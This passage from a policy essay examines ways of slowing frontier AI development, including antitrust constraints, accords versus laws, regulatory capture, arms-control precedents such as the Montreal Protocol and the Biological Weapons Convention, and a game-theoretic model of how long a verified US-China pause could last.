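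If the companies agreed to limit how fast they develop AI, safety might not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a society of professional engineers that banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and said that an industry that believes it should be an exception should make its case to Congress. AI companies that say competition makes them careless are making much the same argument.

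Antitrust experts disagree about how broadly that precedent applies. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert opinions, several respondents think courts can already tell narrow safety cooperation from a cartel, and one suggests that companies work through a standards body. Another doubts that the law lets anyone weigh safety against lost competition, and cites the engineers' case. Most respondents oppose a formal exemption but would welcome government guidance. One of them warns that industries have long used safety as an excuse to limit competition.

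The Justice Department can give such guidance in a business review letter, in which it states whether it intends to challenge a plan that companies have described. That would reassure companies that want to share incident reports or agree on a common test. But it would not prevent private lawsuits like this one. A company that joined a shared speed limit would still risk having to pay three times the damages its customers could prove.

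### An accord, an exemption or a law

The government could encourage companies to slow down, permit them to agree on it, or require it.

| Remedy | Who has to comply | Who enforces it | Private antitrust suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary accord | Nobody, legally | Nobody | Still possible if companies agree on a speed |
| Antitrust exemption | Nobody, unless companies reach an agreement | Mostly the companies themselves | Blocked for whatever the exemption covers |
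| Law | Every frontier developer in the country | A government agency and the courts | Little basis, because companies are obeying a law |

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI chose the first remedy on 29 September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord gives competitors a common idea of good practice, and it includes Meta, whose chief executive had suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. But as reported, its terms cover how each company supervises itself and set no limit on the speed of development.

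An exemption would remove a legal risk without giving anyone a reason to slow down. Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Whatever the motive, an agreement under an exemption could collapse if one capable company stayed out. Google is an example of the difficulty of slowing down. Hassabis supported pacing in September, but on 29 November Google DeepMind credited the latest advance in its Gemini models to AI improving itself.

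In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law requiring companies to submit to outside testing, accept embedded evaluators, and assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block a dangerous model even if the company planned to use it only in-house. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait. The law would also limit the pace of frontier development more generally, either by capping the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable or, as Amodei prefers, by stopping models at certain capability thresholds until safety has caught up.

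Suppose a 90-day wait sets a company back two months. If a company with a three-month lead waits alone, it loses most of that lead. If all its domestic rivals must wait too, their relative positions stay roughly the same. A law therefore removes much of the competitive reason for haste, which a voluntary accord cannot do.

It is uncertain how much time the wait would gain. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is absurdly short. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of its models would lead to dangerous self-improvement. On that assumption, six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

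Lifland's estimates allow for this.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are the middle values of wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that the law starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only significantly better models, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. An agency could prevent this by adding the steps together.

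Lifland would rather limit the computing power used for AI research than make progress depend on proof of safety. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputes over which models are safe. He also expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. No domestic law could provide that much time without letting China overtake.

A law also has to be hard to evade. The blogger thezvi supports outside audits but worries that a company could pass them without being careful. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law but follows another. He also thinks companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

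The greatest obstacle may be political. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are growing and that the balance of power in Washington is about to change. But Trump can veto a bill and has promised never to "stifle" AI. States can pass laws without him. Amodei, citing urgency, wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI published its November memo a few hours after Amodei's essay. The memo proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and his co-author, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it.

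They suggest measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

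Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't measure the improvement a model gets from reasoning step by step. Under an agreement that relied on perplexity alone, a company could make a model much more capable without getting closer to the limit. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal software.

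The memo does not say where the first threshold should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it, and it assigns no particular role to government. Its proposal therefore has the same weakness as the accord, though its goal is more useful. OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". To know this, a company needs to hear from someone with access to its rivals. Amodei's evaluators could provide that information to both companies if the law required it.

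### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to get regulation that would suit it. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made a similar complaint about the November essay. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and keep everyone else out. He also asks who would supervise the officials with the power to shut AI down.

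The cost of compliance can favour large companies. If audits and reports cost $50 million a year, that is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's reported revenue but a quarter of the revenue of a company that takes in $200 million. Critics can also cite a draft bill, leaked in October 2026, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress as a recent example of the company seeking favourable terms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. One of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise it.

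The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and mostly distrust the companies. Public scrutiny makes capture harder now, but it will offer less protection in ten years, when the public may have lost interest while the companies will still be sending lawyers to hearings. In his November essay, Amodei answers part of the criticism more directly by opposing broad limits on state law and writing that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from having to pay for harm it causes through carelessness.

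Companies can slow down by agreement, by law or alone, and each option has a problem. If they agree among themselves, their customers may sue them as a cartel. If they ask for a law, critics accuse them of regulatory capture, meaning that they are writing the law for their own benefit. A company that slows down alone avoids both objections but suffers the greatest competitive disadvantage. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to examine a law's details and keep the companies from drafting it, but not to go without a law.

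The effect of the waiting period depends on which models it covers. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, followers could keep working at full speed while the leader waited, which would tend to narrow the leader's advantage. If it applied to every model above a fixed level of capability, the leader might pass that level before the law took effect, and companies that reached it later would face a wait that the leader had avoided.

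## Whether rival states can agree and check one another

If making AI safe takes several years, China has to slow down as well as America, and no American law can make China do so. Each government would have to keep preferring an agreement to a race and be able to detect cheating by the other. Rival states have managed this a few times. Whether their agreements held has depended a good deal on what a country lost by staying out and how easily others could catch it cheating.

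### Trade limits and substitutes in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments turned the cut into a ban. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

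The United States had reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett cites a government estimate that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. They would be worth about $1.4 trillion to it if it acted alone, mostly by preventing skin cancer, and about $3.6 trillion if every country made them. Many other countries had less at stake. They could have benefited from a healthier ozone layer without making cuts themselves, and CFC factories could have moved to those countries.

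The drafters of the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and later could not import refrigerators and air conditioners containing CFCs from them. Barrett argues that these restrictions changed each country's incentives, because staying out meant losing more trade as more countries joined.

Suppose there are 100 equal countries, that each would lose a net 3 by joining after counting the gains from its own cuts, and that an outsider loses 0.1 for every member it cannot trade with. With 20 members, an outsider loses 2, which is less than it would lose by joining, so it stays out. With 40 members it loses 4, so it joins, and each new member increases the loss from staying out. The tipping point is 30 members, below which the treaty falls apart and above which everyone joins. The trade limits turned a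 prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. To ensure that enough countries joined at the start, the drafters had the treaty take effect only when countries with two thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it.

Substitutes for CFCs made joining the treaty cheaper. In the example, if substitutes cut the cost of joining from 3 to 1, the tipping point falls from 30 members to 10. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the replacements. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 rich countries agreed to pay for their switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

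Cheating on CFCs is also hard to hide. In 2018 atmospheric scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China using air measurements from South Korea and Japan, without having to enter a factory. Emissions soon fell again.

An AI treaty could borrow the trade limits. Most countries cannot make advanced chips, so members could put heavy pressure on them to join by threatening to withhold chips. The same threat would add little pressure on China, because it can make some chips and America already denies it the best ones. Offering to sell China more chips if it joined would give it a real incentive, but would also leave it better placed to race if the agreement broke down. Narrower AI tools could substitute for some of what superintelligence promises. But a training run gives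 off nothing that a foreign measuring station could detect.

### A ban on germ weapons that nobody could check

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that America would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever the Soviet Union did. His advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and America already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that America gained nothing by developing a cheap weapon that poorer enemies could copy.

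The decision made a treaty easier to negotiate. In 1972, America, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation.

The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but they learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes,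 defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

People who expect rivals to cheat have good reason to cite this case. Unilateral restraint helped produce a treaty within three years, but the other side did not restrain itself. America was safe anyway, because it did not need germ weapons to deter a country that had them. A government that discovered its rival had secretly built superintelligence might have no comparable way to deter it.

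The lack of inspections also left Soviet leaders, who were cheating, with no way to find out that their suspicions of America were wrong.

Inspection would have been hard, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Negotiators nevertheless began drafting inspection rules in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and American companies' commercial secrets.

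### Why inspection thorough enough to reassure may expose too much

The American objection of 2001 fits a general theory that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman set out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). If two rivals both cut their weapons by half, both would save money and neither would necessarily be weaker relative to the other, yet rivals seldom agree to do this. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because each side must reveal enough to assure the other that it is complying, but what it reveals may also help the other to attack.

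Suppose inspectors must see 60% of a rival's weapons programme before a country can be confident that the rival is complying, but seeing 40% makes the rival vulnerable. No agreement is possible, even if both governments are honest and want one. If satellites and better instruments reduce the share inspectors must see to 30%, an agreement becomes possible even if the governments trust each other no more than before.

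Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40% of all arming worldwide over the past two centuries. In Iraq, UN inspectors were looking for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein had secretly destroyed most of what they were looking for, but he still obstructed them, partly because he feared they would help America find and kill him. He had some reason to fear this, since American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services, and in December 1998 American missiles and aircraft struck buildings those services used.

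Governments have got round the problem by banning only what they can check from far away, or by letting inspectors see very little. In 1963 America, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside. They left out underground tests, largely because America wanted inspections on Soviet soil and Khrushchev regarded those as spying. After a 1987 treaty banned a class of medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside the gate of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They could measure and X-ray large containers as they left, but could not enter the factory.

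A government that plans to cheat will also say that inspections threaten its security, so nobody can tell from a government's objections alone whether Coe and Vaynman's explanation applies. Their theory is still useful, because two governments that cannot make themselves trust each other may be able to design an inspection that reveals less.

The danger of exposing secrets to inspectors is greater for AI in one respect, because someone with full access to a company's computers might copy its best model, while an inspector who learns a missile's shape still doesn't have the missile. American companies already accuse Chinese companies of copying from them with only the access a customer has.

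### Chip counts, audits and declared training runs

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed an agreement called Plan A. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives its outline. America and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause,

- each country declares its computing power,
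- inspectors count chips and audit data centres,
- companies train models only in audited clusters of chips, and
- researchers on both sides make their work transparent.

Counting chips is the easiest part of checking compliance. Inspectors can check a declared list by sampling it. If 3% of the chips on the list are missing from their racks and inspectors ask to see 100 at random, the chance that they find none missing is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. But a sample cannot reveal chips that never appeared on the list, such as smuggled ones or the output of an undeclared factory. Inspectors would also have to watch the few factories that make advanced chips and record where each chip goes.

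A large data centre would be difficult to hide. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips use about 140 megawatts, enough for 100,000 homes. A follower may not need so many. In Gan's example, the follower gets most of its progress by copying, so its own research is equivalent to what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would achieve. If the leader had a million chips, 1.7% would be 17,000 chips using about 24 megawatts, and a data centre of that size would be much easier to disguise as an ordinary factory.

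Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the recorded training. If the results did not match the snapshots, the record would be false. Inspectors could repeat the training on computers that both sides had checked, so that nobody could take the model.

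The method works better for the long, regular training runs of 2023 than for current training. Many models now learn by attempting problems, which is hard to distinguish from answering a customer. Researchers can also find better training methods through small experiments or on paper. An agreement could probably stop a country from openly training a much larger model, but it would have more trouble stopping a team of 200 people from learning how to train models more cheaply. Plan A's demand for transparent research is meant to address this, but it is also the demand most likely to face Coe and Vaynman's problem.

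### How long a pause could last

Plan A requires the two countries to hold back for five years. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model of how long such an agreement could last. In his main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped.

Once the leader stops, a follower six months behind needs more than six months to catch up, because copying adds less as the gap closes. In a simplified version of the model, suppose that before the leader stops, the follower advances 1 unit a month through its own research and 3.9 units through copying. At this combined rate of 4.9 units a month, a six-month gap is 29.4 units. Copying closes 3.9/29.4, or about 13%, of the remaining gap each month. Closing the whole gap therefore takes ln(4.9)/0.133, or about 12 months.

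The follower's 12-month catch-up time shrinks during a pause because both countries go on adding chips. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. Since four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research, the follower could do its own research twice as fast after a year. It would be no closer to the leader than before, but if it secretly resumed work, it would need 8.6 months to catch up after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause.

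Whether a country would be tempted to attempt a breakout depends on the payoffs. Gan values survival at 1 for each country and control of the technology at another 4. The two countries split the 4 equally unless one gets away with a breakout. He sets the risk of catastrophe at 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

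| What a country does | Calculation | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks out, and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Pauses, and so does the rival | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Races against a racing rival | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Goes on pausing while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that breaks out may find that its rival discovers the secret in time and starts racing again, which brings the cheat's payoff down to 1.0. If the chance of discovery is *p*, cheating does not pay when

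1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5

which requires *p* to be at least 32%. The rival would carry out its threat, because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6.

Monitoring becomes more expensive as the pause goes on, because inspectors have less time to discover a breakout. If they have six months instead of twelve, they must look about twice as hard. Each country gains 1.5 from mutual restraint (2.5 instead of 1.0), so it will spend no more than that on monitoring.

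| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to each country | Worth paying? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Just |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, both countries could still deter cheating, but neither would think it worthwhile.

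### What would lengthen or shorten it

Gan varies the example to see what moves that date.

| Change to the example | Mutual restraint remains worthwhile until |
| --- | --- |
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never is |
| A country needs two months to restart after discovering a breakout | Month 10.9 |
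| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, and does not copy | It never is |

Shared safety research makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by ending it. Gan assumes a 36-month pause. The model reaches its limit at month 31.8 because the pause would then end before a country that cheated could catch up, not because restraint fails at that point.

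Given the effect of computing power, an agreement could also bar both countries from adding chips, which Plan A's inspectors could enforce while they were counting chips. In the model, the follower would then need 12 months to catch up however long the pause lasted, and monitoring would never become too expensive. But governments would give up much more economically, since the same chips run AI for hospitals and offices. The limit would also conflict with Parrack's suggestion that America keep building data centres while it slows research.

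Equal computing power makes agreement harder. A follower with as many chips as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, which is too short for an agreement to begin unless monitoring became cheaper. American chip controls therefore make it easier for America to accept a pause. They don't reassure China, which would have to worry about a secret programme in a country that was already ahead and had more chips. In his main example, Gan assumes that the follower, such as China, always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. When he lets growing computing power shorten that time too, restraint stops being worthwhile at month 12.4.

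### Which numbers are assumed

Gan took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and used them to calculate how much of the follower's progress must come from copying (81% in the full model). He also chose the payoffs, the rate at which chips accumulate and the cost of monitoring, and he says no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control. The 18.9-month figure therefore depends on these assumptions and is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

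The result depends heavily on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. If Gan uses the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race at the start of the pause is so deadly that a country would rather let its rival cheat than race against it, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk is much lower, the agreement lasts only a few days, because the countries gain too little from pausing to make inspectors worth paying for.

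The model's standard for inspection is also low. A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Governments that fear for their survival may well insist on a chance closer to 90% than to 32%. At 90%, by Gan's formula, each country would have to pay 27 × ln(10)/12, or about 5.2, for an agreement worth 1.5, even at the start of the pause.

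The cost of monitoring covers only resources and, as Gan notes, leaves out the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe. If American officials thought the security loss from admitting Chinese inspectors was as great as the expense of paying for them, counting both would double the cost, and no agreement could begin.

Other simplifications exaggerate the difficulty. Gan assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking a paused leader, but in his own example a leader that paused for the full 36 months while its rival cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He also does not model governments that expect to renew an agreement repeatedly, an expectation that tends to make cheating less attractive.

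In his scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, and a two-year pause lowers it to 7%. This assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. If the other country goes on to finish its own project, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 79%. A pause between two countries is therefore worth much more if they agree beforehand on what happens when it ends.

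Plan A's five-year pause would last well beyond all of these dates. In a variant with slower AI progress and a six-year pause, restraint stops being worthwhile at month 19.1, or at month 27.8 if the two countries match each other's safety research. A five-year pause would therefore require much cheaper inspections, a limit on chips, or governments that value the agreement more than Gan assumes. Even then, both countries could race, because in his model each does best to race if it expects the other to.

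### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but so far neither has accepted any limit on developing it.

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced an AI dialogue but gave no date. Washington did not at first issue a matching statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first session had taken place by late September. When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards on AI and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

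The United States and China agreed to continue the dialogue, with another meeting by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. If a swarm of AI agents got out of control in one country, a quick and honest warning could help the other defend itself, and might stop it from mistaking the swarm for a deliberate attack. But each government can decide for itself when to use the channel.

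The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help a later agreement, since a limit on dangerous capabilities is of little use until both sides measure them the same way.

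China's reported dismissal of Amodei's call as fearmongering does not settle what it would do if America offered a slowdown on equal terms. The foreign ministry and the state-run Global Times were objecting to a plan that would slow AI while keeping advanced chips from China, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while America restricted China's access to computing power, and neither government has given a clear answer.

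Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after America tightened its limits on remote access to chips, a move China opposed. Xi said at the meeting that the two countries should work together to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His statement is compatible with a limit on development but doesn't commit China to one.

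Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He added that this would not affect their competition for supremacy in AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding. China's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to a Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The report adds that Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control, so the newer promise is broader.

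TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds still counts as a human being involved, and satellites can't show how long he considered it.

The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced on 20 November came with no terms, timetable or method of enforcement, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He admitted to worrying that the technology "may be too super."

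None of these understandings limits how capable an AI system either country may build, how quickly, or with how many chips. They also do not require either country to declare its chips or admit inspectors. They are therefore not evidence that the two countries would keep to a pause, though they weaken the claim that China will not even discuss the danger.

Some observers have compared the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline limited no weapons either, yet less than two months later the two governments signed a ban on nuclear tests in the air. But they had been negotiating about tests since 1958 and knew how to detect one. American and Chinese negotiators have had much less practice, and their experts have not yet shown that they could detect a secret training run.

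Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If they wanted the guardrails to lead to a limit on development, they could begin by telling each other how many advanced chips their countries have and letting the other side check a sample. That wouldn't slow either country down and would reveal far less than letting inspectors look at a model.
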